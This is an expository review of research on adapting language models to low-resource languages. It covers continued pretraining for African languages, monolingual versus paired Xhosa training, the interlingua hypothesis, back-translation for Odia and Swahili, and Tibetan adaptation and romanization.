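Results from a different kind of training support this reading. Another team had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 4,060 translated health documents from the same collection. That model scored 68.0 when translating into English, nearly 11 points better than the Llama trained on 25 billion tokens of mixed text, but 47.8 when translating into the African languages, nearly 11 points worse. A few thousand examples were enough to teach the model to use what it understood, but not to write Hausa. The one exception was Yoruba, where the fine-tuned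 model was 4 points better from English and 15 points better into English.

Qwen 3 8B shows the same imbalance when translating single sentences. Its average score across 24 African languages rose by 33 points for translation into those languages and by 14 points for translation out of them.

### Why a weak starter finished ahead

Averaged over the seven tests, Qwen 3 8B rose from 33.47 to 59.08. Only Qwen 3 4B started lower, and it rose from 31.49 to 54.94. Gemma 3 12B started at 54.80, more than 21 points ahead of Qwen 3 8B, and ended at 58.82. Of these languages, Qwen 3 officially supports only Afrikaans, Swahili and some forms of Arabic, whereas Google trained Gemma 3 on many languages. Yu and colleagues conclude that a strong model is a better starting point than one that already knows some of the language.

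School mathematics shows how this could work. Before training, Qwen 3 8B solved 86% of the problems in English and 8% in Hausa. After training, it solved 49% in Hausa. The model could already do the arithmetic and only had to learn to understand the questions in Hausa. The table ranks all seven base models by their scores on English mathematics before training. Its translation scores cover only translation from English into the African languages.

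| Base model | Mathematics in English, before | Mathematics in African languages, before → after | Translation into African languages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 88.0 | 16.6 → 45.0 | 23.8 → 63.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 85.8 | 11.2 → 39.7 | 21.1 → 62.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84.4 | 8.3 → 33.1 | 20.2 → 59.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.8 | 20.8 → 30.5 | 32.1 → 63.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.4 | 25.2 → 32.1 | 44.1 → 65.0 |
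| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 8.1 → 17.5 | 26.7 → 63.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.5 | 10.2 → 14.9 | 35.4 → 55.0 |

After training, the models rank in the same order as they had in English, except for one swapped pair. Their scores in African languages before training predict very little. Reading comprehension follows nearly the same pattern.

In translation, by contrast, six of the seven models ended between 60 and 65. Llama 3.1 is much weaker at mathematics than any Qwen model, but it translates into African languages about as well as Qwen 3 14B. All seven models were trained on nearly the same African-language text, which seems to have determined how well they write in those languages. How well they could reason in them depended mostly on how well they could already reason in English.

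Gemma 3 12B, which already understood most of these languages, gained only four points overall, almost all from translation and mathematics. Its reading comprehension stayed at about 69%, and its topic classification accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.1%.

The general claim calls for caution because the model families differ in many ways at once, and Qwen is known for mathematics. Qwen 3 8B's low starting score may be partly a failure of the test, because it did worse than the smaller Qwen model on topic classification even in English (72% against 82%). That would exaggerate its improvement. Yu and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that Qwen adapts quickly because its pretraining covered 119 languages, which would make it a case of broad language exposure after all.

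The comparison of Qwen 3 4B with Qwen 3.5 4B is fairer, since they have the same size and developer, and the newer model supports many more languages. Qwen 3.5 led by 14.5 points before training and by 2.2 afterwards, when it was slightly behind in mathematics, 30.5 to 33.1. Earlier exposure to the languages thus helped much less after training, though it was still an advantage. Using five times as much code and mathematics brought Qwen 3.5's mathematics score to 34.2, although that run was also about eight billion tokens longer.

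The results give only weak support to the abstract's claim that the mixture of training data was the primary driver of the gains. Among the mixtures that contained code and mathematics, scores on any one test differed by about three points at most, while the final average ranged from 47.88 with Gemma 3 4B as the base model to 63.58 with Qwen 3 14B. The adapted Qwen 3 14B also scored higher than the unadapted Gemma 3 27B, which scored 60.71.

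An outside test gives some support to these gains. NileAGI, a group working on models that can run on cheap local hardware, collected 2,569 multiple-choice questions on Swahili as a school subject, covering grammar, vocabulary, comprehension and literature. The adapted Qwen 3.5 4B answered 50.3% correctly, compared with 35.4% for the ordinary Qwen 3.5 4B and 22.4% for guessing. The two models received different prompts, so the training may not account for the whole gap. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which had no special training on African languages, scored higher than both, at 54.8%.

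### Languages left out of the mixture

Yu and colleagues also tested languages they had not trained on. Averaged over Lingala, Luganda and Wolof, the change in score ranged from a loss of 4.8 points for Gemma 3 12B to a gain of 4.4 for Qwen 3 8B, though most models' scores hardly changed. They suggest that Lingala may have benefited from related Bantu languages in the training data, such as Swahili and Kinyarwanda.

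The gain was mostly in Luganda, another Bantu language. On the five tests other than translation and exam knowledge, Qwen 3 8B gained 15 points in Luganda and 1.5 in Lingala, and lost 0.3 in Wolof, which is not a Bantu language. Luganda and Kinyarwanda are close relatives within the Bantu family, and Lingala is more distant from both. Qwen 3.5 4B's score for translation from English into Luganda also doubled, from 20.2 to 40.3, although the training mixture contained no Luganda. Its score for Lingala rose only from 16.6 to 19.0.

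Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.5 4B with 30 more languages in the mixture, five of which their tests cover: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. The average score for these five was 32.33 before continued training, 32.02 after training on the original 20 languages, and 31.97 with more code and mathematics added. It rose to 48.58 when the mixture included the five languages themselves. The score for translation into Lingala rose from 18.2 to 60.2.

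The training used only 42 million tokens of Luganda, 24 million of Lingala and 11 million of Twi, each repeated five times. This small amount of text improved results in Twi far more than some 25 billion tokens of other text had. Adding the new languages left the average score for the original 20 unchanged at 58.30.

Lugha-Llama had shown much the same for exam questions. Plain WURA text raised accuracy from 30.6% to 35.4% across the 11 tested African languages that Buzaaba and colleagues had trained on. In the same five left-out languages, accuracy went from 28.8% to 28.2%, and Luganda did no better than the others. Having a close relative of a language in the training mixture seems to help a model read and write that language a little, but not answer exam questions in it. Other studies of related languages, from Québec French to Galician, test such transfer more directly.

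### What the models lost in English and French

Most models got worse in both English and French, even though the mixture contained a billion tokens of web text in each. The table gives averages over the tests available in each language.

| Base model | English, before → after | French, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 → 60.6 | 55.0 → 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.1 → 56.6 | 49.6 → 45.5 |
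| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9 → 71.2 | 66.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.1 → 78.7 | 73.9 → 71.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.4 → 79.9 | 76.7 → 74.1 |

Llama lost the most in English and Qwen 3 8B the least. Llama's losses varied widely by task. Its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 66.3% in topic classification, from 52.8% to 43.8% in inference and from 87.6% to 79.3% in reading comprehension, but rose slightly in mathematics, from 53.5% to 55.5%.

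Yu and colleagues ran the same tests on the Lugha-Llama model that Buzaaba and colleagues had trained on WURA alone, and found almost the reverse pattern of losses in English. The model kept its accuracy in topic classification (80.5%) and most of its reading comprehension (84.5%), but its mathematics fell to 40.9%, probably because its training included no added mathematics or code. The training was also lighter, with 10 billion tokens and a fifth of the learning rate, which may explain why the model kept its other abilities. The two runs also used different text, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

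The more heavily trained model did better in African languages overall, averaging 49.41 against 45.94 for Lugha-Llama. Most of its lead comes from translation (63.6 against 49.9), understanding requests (71.2 against 62.3) and mathematics (17.5 against 9.5). Lugha-Llama was ahead in topic classification, 75.8 to 69.1, and by a point or two in inference. The heavier training had also lowered Llama's English scores most in topic classification. Since both models were trained on a great deal of African-language text, the more heavily trained model's weakness in topic classification is more likely to lie in its ability to answer this kind of question than in its knowledge of any one language.

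## Xhosa: learning to translate without paired text

Yu and colleagues raised a small model's translation score by almost 27 points with plain web text, but they did not train a model on paired text alone for comparison. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with Xhosa, a Bantu language that about eight million South Africans speak as their first language. The researchers trained one copy of a model on ordinary text and another on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. Translation from Xhosa into English improved about equally in both.

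The team adapted two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and TinyAya 3B, a smaller multilingual model from Cohere. Each run made one pass over 100 million tokens and trained only rank-16 LoRA matrices. The monolingual mixture was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, added to limit forgetting. Its 80 million Xhosa tokens are a lot for the language, since Yu and colleagues found only about 268 million in three large web collections. For the paired mixture, the team used translated sentences from OPUS MT560, a public collection, and presented the pairs in both directions.

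Brinton and colleagues tested the models with few-shot prompts on FLORES sentences only before and after training, so the scores can't show whether the models improved at reading Xhosa before they improved at writing it.

### How BLEU works

The scores are in BLEU, which compares a model's translation with a human translation, called the reference. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates a precision, the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. A word that occurs once in the reference counts as a match only once, however often the output repeats it.

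BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a model from scoring well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter output of c words and a reference of r words, it is exp(1 − r/c), so an output half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. Testers add up the counts over the whole test set before calculating the precisions, and usually multiply the final score by 100.

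Suppose the reference is "the teacher closed the window before the lesson began" and the model writes "shut" instead of "closed". The output matches 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 3 of 6 sequences of four, for a score of 66. This harmless synonym lowers the score by a third, as much as the wrong word "opened" would.

BLEU penalizes errors especially heavily in Xhosa, where one word can express a whole English phrase. *Ndiyakuthanda* means "I love you", and a wrong prefix makes the entire word count as an error. Xhosa sentences also have fewer words, so they contain fewer four-word sequences. A five-word sentence has only two, and if a word in the middle is wrong, neither will match. Scores for translation into Xhosa therefore can't be compared directly with scores for translation into English.

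### What each kind of text taught

| Direction | Llama 3.1 8B: base | Monolingual text | Paired text | TinyAya 3B: base | Monolingual text | Paired text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| French to Xhosa | 0.57 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| German to Xhosa | 0.91 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 0.96 | 2.13 | 1.95 |
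| French to English | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 | 40.70 | 40.26 | 38.11 |
| German to English | 42.69 | 42.76 | 39.80 | 40.20 | 41.21 | 39.58 |

From Xhosa into English, training on monolingual text produced 99% of the gain from paired text on Llama and 73% on TinyAya. These percentages are imprecise because the score can evidently move by two points for reasons unrelated to Xhosa, which is more than the gap between the two kinds of text on either model. The team also ran the comparison on Llama with German and with Thai in place of Xhosa. Llama's Xhosa-to-English score, initially 16.84, rose to 19.13 after monolingual training on German, presumably without any Xhosa, and fell to 14.90 after paired training on German. Llama's gain of eight points from Xhosa text is much larger than these shifts.

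Translation into Xhosa remained poor after training on either paired or monolingual text. On Llama, paired text raised the English-to-Xhosa score by 2.9 points and monolingual text by 1.1, but paired text had no such advantage when the source language was German. On TinyAya, monolingual text was slightly ahead from all three source languages. Some of the lead from paired text on Llama may come from practice with the test's format, since both the training and the test involve writing Xhosa after an English sentence. With scores this low, though, a few matching words can change the ranking.

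For German and Thai, which Llama already translated fairly well, neither monolingual nor paired text helped consistently. Monolingual training left the scores nearly unchanged, while paired training lowered the English-to-Thai score from 15.21 to 10.31.

Paired text also damaged French and German more, lowering Llama's French-to-English score by 4.4 points, compared with 1.0 for monolingual text. The team acknowledges that this comparison is unfair, because only the monolingual mixture contained French and German. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) found similar losses in models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Fine-tuning on as few as 18,000 paired examples improved general translation quality but weakened other abilities, such as controlling formality and translating idioms by meaning. Adding monolingual text preserved more of these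 abilities and produced better translations than paired text alone.

### The interlingua hypothesis

Brinton and colleagues explain the Xhosa result with what they call the interlingua hypothesis. In machine translation, an interlingua is an intermediate representation that belongs to no particular language. According to the hypothesis, the first half of a model's layers turns a sentence into language-neutral features, such as who did what to whom, and the second half produces text from those features, even when the model is only continuing English text. Translation would then require only the ability to read one language and write the other, without separate machinery for each pair of languages.

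This would greatly reduce what a model has to learn. There are 552 directions of translation among 24 languages, but only 24 languages to read and 24 to write. To translate Xhosa into English, a model that already reads and writes English would only need to learn to read Xhosa, which it can do from Xhosa text.

Other experiments support the idea of shared features. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) reports that a model translated a concept better after researchers replaced its internal representation of the concept with the average of the concept's representations in several languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes grammatical features that many languages share and shows that changing them alters a model's translations in a controlled way.

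### Predicting translation from skill in each language

If translation needs only reading and writing, a model's score on any pair should follow from its skill in the two languages separately. Brinton and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23 8B with a linear formula, in which S is the source language, T the target language of the translation, and l the model's score on a test in one language:

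BLEU from S to T = β_S × l_S + β_T × l_T + β₀

They then added a term for the product of the two skills, l_S × l_T, reasoning that it should improve the predictions if particular language pairs had mechanisms of their own. The table shows how much of the variation in BLEU each test explains across the translation directions between 18 languages.

| Test of skill in one language | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya-23 8B |
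|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 5% | 0% |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair | 29% | 24% |
| How strongly the model prefers the grammatical sentence | 32% | 23% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 74% | 51% |

The extra term added at most 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a product of two skills does not measure how two languages are related. It would miss a special mechanism for Spanish and Portuguese, for example. A better test in the same paper predicts each score using only the model's average for the source language and its average for the target language. These averages explain 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya-23, so effects specific to a language pair can account for at most 7% and 12%.

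Even this evidence has another possible explanation. If a model had a separate mechanism for each language pair, and each worked better the more text the model had seen in both languages, the averages would predict its scores equally well. The strong result for exam questions also fits this explanation, since a model usually knows more in the languages it has seen most.

Perplexity, the most direct measure of language modelling, has almost no predictive value in the regression. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the tokenizer splits some languages into many more pieces than others, so perplexity per token isn't comparable across languages. All 18 languages in the table are also well documented, so the regression shows little about languages like Xhosa.

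Translation quality depends more on the model's skill in the language it writes than in the language it reads. In the exam-question formula, β_T is about three times β_S for Llama and 1.7 times for Aya-23. For Llama, the variance of average BLEU is also 9.3 times as large across the languages it writes as across those it reads. Some of this difference comes from BLEU itself, which gives lower scores to languages with long, variable words when the model writes them but not when it reads them.

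Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, found a similar imbalance without using BLEU. They had the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23 8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed translation. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When a final answer was wrong, they checked whether an earlier layer had produced the right word in another language. If it had, they attributed the error to the writing stage, and otherwise to the understanding stage.

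The writing stage accounted for more than half of the errors in 78% of the language pairs for Llama and 65% for Aya-23. When the target was Marathi, the middle layers often had the right word in another language, but the last layers failed to produce it in Marathi. When the source was Telugu, Aya-23 usually didn't find the right word at any layer, even if the target was French. The method favors the middle layers because it accepts a match in any language at any of several layers. The results still suggest why Llama's reading of Xhosa may have improved so much more than its writing. Only about half of the correct words in Llama's middle layers were English, so these layers don't simply translate everything into English first.

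### Attention heads that serve more than one task

The hypothesis also predicts that the parts of a model that matter for translation should matter for tasks within one language. Brinton and colleagues looked for such parts among the attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. For each of 56 directions between eight languages, the team measured how much more probable the correct translation became when the prompt contained the matching source sentence instead of an unrelated one:

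M = ln P(translation | matching source) − ln P(translation | unrelated source)

They then estimated, for each head, how much M would change if that head's output came from the prompt with the unrelated sentence. The most influential heads were mostly the same in every direction. Nine of Llama's ten most influential heads ranked in the top 30 for all 56 directions, and all ten were in layers 13 and 14 of 32.

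Next, the team disabled the ten most helpful heads for each target language by replacing each head's output with its average. BLEU fell in all eight languages, by about twice as much as when they disabled ten random heads in the same layers. Disabling the helpful heads also weakened the models' preference for the right answer to exam questions more than disabling random heads did.

The same experiment on grammar barely supports the hypothesis. Disabling the translation heads reduced Llama's preference for grammatical sentences by 0.092, from an average of 8.64, while disabling random heads reduced it by 0.069. In Aya-23, disabling random heads had the larger effect. The paper's conclusion still lists grammar among the abilities that share these heads. A simpler explanation is that the heads carry information from a question or source sentence to the place where the model writes its answer,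 which translation and exams require but comparing the probabilities of two sentences does not.

The writing half of the process may also have several steps. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), researchers took Llama 3 8B as it translated "the green car" into French and replaced one layer's activations with those from a translation of "the red chair" into Dutch. In these phrases, French puts the noun first and Dutch puts the adjective first. A swap at layer 14 changed only the word order, so the model began with the French word for "green". A swap at layer 17 produced the Dutch word for "green", and one at layer 19 produced the Dutch word for "red". The model had determined the word order first, then the language, then the meaning of the word. The same order appeared in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the word-order effect was usually small. The finding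 is compatible with shared meaning in the middle layers, but it suggests that writing Xhosa may involve several skills, which a model might learn at different speeds.

### Copying before translating

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights from scratch on nine languages to see the order in which translation develops. They saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. Half of the text was English, and the rest was split equally among German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese. At each checkpoint, the model translated 100 single words in all 72 directions between the languages, after seeing five solved examples.

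The model first learned to copy. After 9.5 billion tokens, it could repeat a word in the same language 94% of the time and passed over 90% of simple grammar tests in the European languages. It also copied when asked to translate. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, up to 56% of its answers copied either an answer from the solved examples or the word it was supposed to translate. Copying sometimes gave the right answer. For example, *ala* means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. But copying the start of a word sometimes led the model to a wrong answer. Asked for the French for *irrtümlich* ("mistaken" in German), it copied the first token, "irr", and wrote *irréparable*.

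More than three quarters of the test words share no tokens with their translation, so the model can't translate them by copying. It first got some of these right after about 11 billion tokens, and copying errors then declined. By the end of the run, at 37 billion tokens, it translated 32.1% of all the test words correctly. It had translated 57.8% of them correctly at one or more checkpoints, but it got many of those wrong at the end.

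The model's internal ability to translate developed faster than its translation scores improved. Körner and colleagues replaced the six middle layers of the finished model with those from earlier checkpoints, keeping the bottom ten and top eight layers. With middle layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final accuracy. By then, the middle layers, where the shared representations should be, had nearly finished developing, while the layers that process input and produce output in particular languages still needed much more training.

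Llama 3.1 already had working middle layers when its Xhosa training began, so it may have needed only to connect Xhosa to them. That would explain how 100 million tokens raised the Xhosa-to-English score by eight points, even though the small model needed about a hundred times as much text to translate its first dissimilar words.

The study leaves open whether a pretrained model goes through the same stages when it learns a new language. Llama could already copy and translate before it saw the Xhosa text, and it learned one new language after the others, whereas the model in the study learned nine at once. The team also tested single words in well-documented languages, and warns that copying may give way to translation at a different point with other test words or training data. Still, copying remains a common failure in pretrained models. When Yuan and colleagues asked the first LLaMA model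 to translate from English, it mostly repeated the source.

### The paired text that was already there

The monolingual Xhosa run added no paired sentences, but the base model had almost certainly seen some in its original training, because web text contains incidental translations. Körner and colleagues, who also added no paired text, estimated that between 0.24% (Chinese and Indonesian) and 1.61% (English and Spanish) of sentences in their data had a translation nearby in the training stream. Brinton and colleagues don't name the source of their Xhosa text, so it is also unclear how much English translation it contained.

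When Shao and colleagues removed the bilingual documents from their web corpus, average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about 0.3% of the text, raised it to 20.2. When they instead restored documents that mixed languages without translating, which were five times as common, BLEU rose only to 12.4. Without any bilingual documents, the models often failed to switch language. In a sample of English-to-German translations, only 44% of the outputs were in German, and most of the rest were in English.

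In the same study, the researchers checked whether each word's nearest neighbour in the other language, judged by the model's internal representations, was its translation. At layer 6, this was true of 41% of words in the ordinary model and 20% in the model trained without bilingual documents. Matching whole sentences this way worked almost equally well in both models. Monolingual text seems to be enough to align rough meanings across languages, but precise links between words depend heavily on paired text.

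Pairing also helped the English–Swahili model that Huang and colleagues trained first on joined documents and then on separate ones. It scored 13.18 BLEU, compared with 9.07 for a model trained on the same documents separately throughout. Most of the gain was in translation from English into Swahili.

The Xhosa result shows only that monolingual text can improve translation in a model that has already learned to connect languages, partly from paired text, and that understands some of the new language. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to how a fully trained model translates. Their models are also small, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Xhosa is the only low-resource language they trained on.

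### Making pairs out of plain text

Plain text can also teach translation more directly. In back-translation, a model translates a human-written sentence in Odia, an Indian language, into English, then trains on producing the original sentence from its own translation. The model's translation mistakes appear only in the input, so it still learns to write from human text. The method was common in translation systems before large language models. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) compared it with continued pretraining on Llama 3.2 3B for Odia and Swahili.

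Both methods used the same 40,000 English sentences and 40,000 in the other language, plus 1,000 human-translated pairs. The table gives xCOMET scores, multiplied by 100, for test sentences similar to the training text.

| Training | Into Odia | Odia to English | Into Swahili | Swahili to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 16.8 | 38.8 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 pairs | 42.1 | 45.2 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
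| Continued pretraining, then 1,000 pairs | 58.7 | 57.3 | 46.5 | 67.2 |
| Back-translation with 1,000 pairs | 66.3 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| Back-translation with 1,000 pairs, more careful search | 72.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| 10,000 pairs | 64.3 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 66.1 |

Ordinary back-translation, in which the model picks each word of its own translation partly at random, was better than continued pretraining for translation into Odia and Swahili but worse for translation into English. This agrees with the Llama result in Xhosa, where training on monolingual text nearly matched training on paired text for translation into English but not for translation from English into Xhosa. Practice in reading a language seems to transfer to translation more easily than practice in writing it.

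The more careful version keeps the five most promising partial translations at each step. It produced better English and Odia to train on, and it beat continued pretraining on 15 of 16 measures, including those using a second metric and the FLORES sentences. With 1,000 pairs, it also did better than ordinary fine-tuning with 10,000. The reverse of back-translation, in which the model learns to produce its own translations, failed for Odia. After three rounds, 99% of the model's outputs contained no Odia script.

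Unlike Llama 3.1 with Xhosa, Llama 3.2 3B could hardly translate Odia at first. Back-translation without any human pairs raised its score for translating into Odia only from 20.1 to 23.1. With 100 pairs, the score reached 57.7.

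## Tibetan and romanization: when the writing system is new

Xhosa uses the same alphabet as English, so Llama 3.1 could handle its letters before it knew much of the language. Tibetan has its own alphabet, which only a few other small languages use, such as Dzongkha in Bhutan. A model has to learn the letters as well as the words, with little text to learn from. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025), on a project to adapt language models to Tibetan, reports that a crawl of 55 Tibetan-language websites collected 204,125 pages.

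### Two stages of training

Chen, Lai and Liu (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion weights, in two stages. The first, continued pretraining, was one pass over 200,000 texts, all in Tibetan, including news, literature and religious writing. The second, supervised fine-tuning, was two passes over 50,000 instructions with answers. Four fifths of these were Tibetan questions and answers or translations into Tibetan from Chinese and, less often, English. The rest were general instructions in Chinese, included to preserve the model's Chinese.

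The team scored the model before training and after each stage. In the table, chrF is a measure like BLEU that counts short sequences of characters instead of words, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Before training | After continued pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Tibetan text | 2.98 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| Chinese to Tibetan, BLEU | 0.046 | 0.121 | 0.261 |
| Chinese to Tibetan, chrF | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
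| English to Tibetan, BLEU | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.186 |
| English to Tibetan, chrF | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

Continued pretraining produced 93% of the total drop in loss per token, but only about a third of the gain in BLEU for translation from Chinese. As in Basque, the model became better at predicting text before it became much better at using the language. Here, though, that order comes mostly from the experiment's design, because only the second stage contained explicit translation exercises. Chen and colleagues scored no checkpoints within a stage. They also didn't train a model on the second stage alone, so their results don't show how much the 200,000 texts contributed to the final translations.

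Those translations were probably still very poor. BLEU rose more than fivefold, but the paper doesn't give its scale. On a 0-to-1 scale, the final 0.261 equals 26 on the usual 0-to-100 scale, about what Llama 3.1 reached from Xhosa into English. That is hard to reconcile with a chrF of 6.6, since chrF is normally higher than BLEU. On a 0-to-100 scale, 0.261 is practically zero. The chrF score is also suspiciously low, because even unrelated sentences in the same alphabet usually share more character sequences than that. Either much of the output was not Tibetan or something went wrong in the scoring. The BLEU score also depends on how the testers divide the text, because Tibetan puts a dot between syllables and no space between words.

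The starting perplexity of 2.98 needs similar care. It is far below Llama 2's starting score on Basque, yet this model could barely write Tibetan. The score is probably low because the tokens are short. In the standard encoding, a Tibetan letter takes three bytes, of which the first is always the same and the second has only four possible values. A tokenizer that cuts Tibetan mostly into bytes therefore gives the model many easy predictions. At one token per byte, a perplexity of 2.98 per token would be 2.98³, or about 26, per letter. Chen and colleagues kept the original tokenizer because it already covers the Tibetan script, but a tokenizer can cover a script without having tokens for whole syllables or words.

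They also credit the two-stage design with avoiding catastrophic forgetting. They tested only in Tibetan, so they have no evidence on whether the model kept its Chinese and English. The first stage used Tibetan alone, at half the peak learning rate that severely damaged Llama 2's in-context learning in the Basque-only run, so some loss in those languages seems quite possible.

### Which layers changed

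To see where the model had adapted, the team measured the Euclidean distance between the weights before and after each training stage for each of 435 components. (The abstract names Qwen3 4B as the model in this analysis, but 435 is the number of components in Qwen2.5 3B.) Continued pretraining moved a component by 2.29 on average. The embeddings and the output layer, which turns the model's last activations into a score for each token, moved furthest, by up to 28.6, followed by parts of the feed-forward blocks in layers 21 to 23 of 36. Fine-tuning moved the weights much less, by 0.358 on average, again mostly in the embeddings, the output layer and a few late layers.

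The result is plausible for a new script, because the model has to learn what Tibetan tokens stand for and when to write them, while the middle layers, where other studies find representations shared across languages, may need less change. But the embedding table has many times more entries than any other matrix in the model, and Euclidean distance grows with the number of entries, so the table would show the largest change even if each of its entries had moved no more than those in other matrices.

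Fine-tuning appears to have mostly left the changes from continued pretraining in place, without clearly extending them. Chen and colleagues conclude that it consolidated those changes, because they found a correlation of about 1.0 between the changes in the two stages. But the correlation compares how far the weights moved, not the direction they moved in. If fine-tuning had pushed the weights further the same way, their average distance from the base model would have grown from 2.29 to about 2.65. It grew to 2.33, roughly what a change in an unrelated direction would produce.

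### Why unfamiliar letters slow a model down

Indonesian text contains strings that a model trained on English has already seen, such as "internet", "Berlin" and "2024". *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of research on converting text between scripts, describes these strings as anchor points because they tie meaning in one language to meaning in another. A familiar word also gives the model a clue to the unfamiliar words around it. Tibetan text has very few anchors, apart from the occasional number or Latin abbreviation.

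Related languages can share many words that look different only because the languages use different scripts. Khemchandani, Mehtani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Language Relatedness for Low Web-Resource Language Model Adaptation*, converted text in three Indian languages into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. After conversion, 25.5% of the distinct words in the Punjabi text also occurred in the Hindi text, as did 23.3% of those in the Gujarati text and 10.9% of those in the Bengali text. When they converted the same languages into Latin letters and compared them with English, the overlap was 4.5% to 7.5%, mostly numbers and names.

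The second obstacle is fragmentation, which affects even tokenizers built for the languages they process. For *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer with 100,000 tokens on eight languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam. It still needed about three times as many tokens for text in these three languages as a second tokenizer needed for the same text in Latin letters. All three scripts attach vowel marks to consonants, so the cause may be the rule that broke up Nepali words at such marks. Tibetan also uses vowel marks and stacks consonants, so the rule probably breaks up its syllables as well. Adding new tokens can help with an unseen script, but it doesn't create anchors.

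### One word in two scripts

The Hindi word for "book" is किताब, and the Urdu word is کتاب. They sound the same but have no character in common. Romanization can turn both into *kitaab*, which also resembles Turkish *kitap* and Swahili *kitabu*, so a model trained on any of these languages may recognise it. Most of the studies here use uroman, a free program that converts almost any script into plain Latin letters by rule. Romanized text also takes fewer tokens, and Jayakumar and colleagues cite two- to fourfold reductions.

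Romanization discards information. Uroman removes accents, including tone marks, so Vietnamese *ma* ("ghost"), *má* ("mother") and *mạ* ("rice seedling") all become *ma*. In Chinese, 是 ("to be") and 事 ("matter") both become *shi*. Scripts also differ in which sounds they record. Urdu usually leaves out short vowels, so a program working letter by letter may produce *ktab* instead of *kitaab*. This may be why romanization did not close the gap in shared tokens between Hindi and Urdu in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, although it brought token sharing between Russian and Polish, and between Tamil and Malayalam, to about the level of English and Spanish.

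Converting the text back is harder still, and most people who ask for Tibetan want to read it in Tibetan letters. Some schemes are fully reversible, including one from 2025 described by Jayakumar and colleagues and the Wylie system, which scholars of Tibetan have long used to transcribe the spelling letter by letter. But a scheme that preserves the spelling exactly can lose the resemblance to the English spelling that would have made a word an anchor. For example, the name spelled "Tashi" in English is *bkra shis* in Wylie.

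Romanization often does little harm on tasks that only require reading. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026), Ebing, Keller and Glavaš trained pairs of small models from scratch on six languages, one model on documents in the original script and the other on the same documents in Latin letters. Romanizing with uroman changed the average score on five understanding tasks from 80.3 to 80.7 in Arabic, from 81.0 to 80.7 in Hindi and from 81.8 to 81.6 in Russian. Vietnamese scores did not drop notably even without tone marks, presumably because context usually shows which word the writer meant.

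The Chinese score fell from 78.4 to 74.1, and the Japanese score fell by about three points. A romanization tool that keeps accents roughly halved these losses. The losses were largest on tasks that label individual words, which offer less context. A Tibetan model built for reading might lose as little as the Hindi one did, since Tibetan letters also stand for sounds. The experiment doesn't cover text generation, because these models only fill in missing words.

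### Romanizing early and romanizing late

The early evidence for converting scripts came from models that could not read the target script. Khemchandani and colleagues adapted multilingual BERT to Odia with 20,000 Wikipedia documents and 10,000 new tokens, then tested it on Odia text classification without training it on any labelled Odia. After learning the task from labelled Hindi examples, the model adapted to Odia in its own script scored 53.1, and the one adapted to Odia in Devanagari scored 76.5. A third model, which used Latin letters and learned the task from English examples, scored 63.2. With Devanagari, the Assamese score rose only from 78.6 to 79.8, probably because the model already knew the Assamese script from Bengali.

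Conversion also made up for a lack of text. In tests on Punjabi, Gujarati and Bengali, the full method, which added dictionary-based translations, did better with 20,000 documents than ordinary adaptation with 80,000 in seven of nine comparisons. But conversion can do harm when a language shares its script with a better-documented relative. Jayakumar and colleagues recount a 2021 case in which converting Mingrelian to Latin letters made a model worse because it removed the script Mingrelian shares with Georgian.

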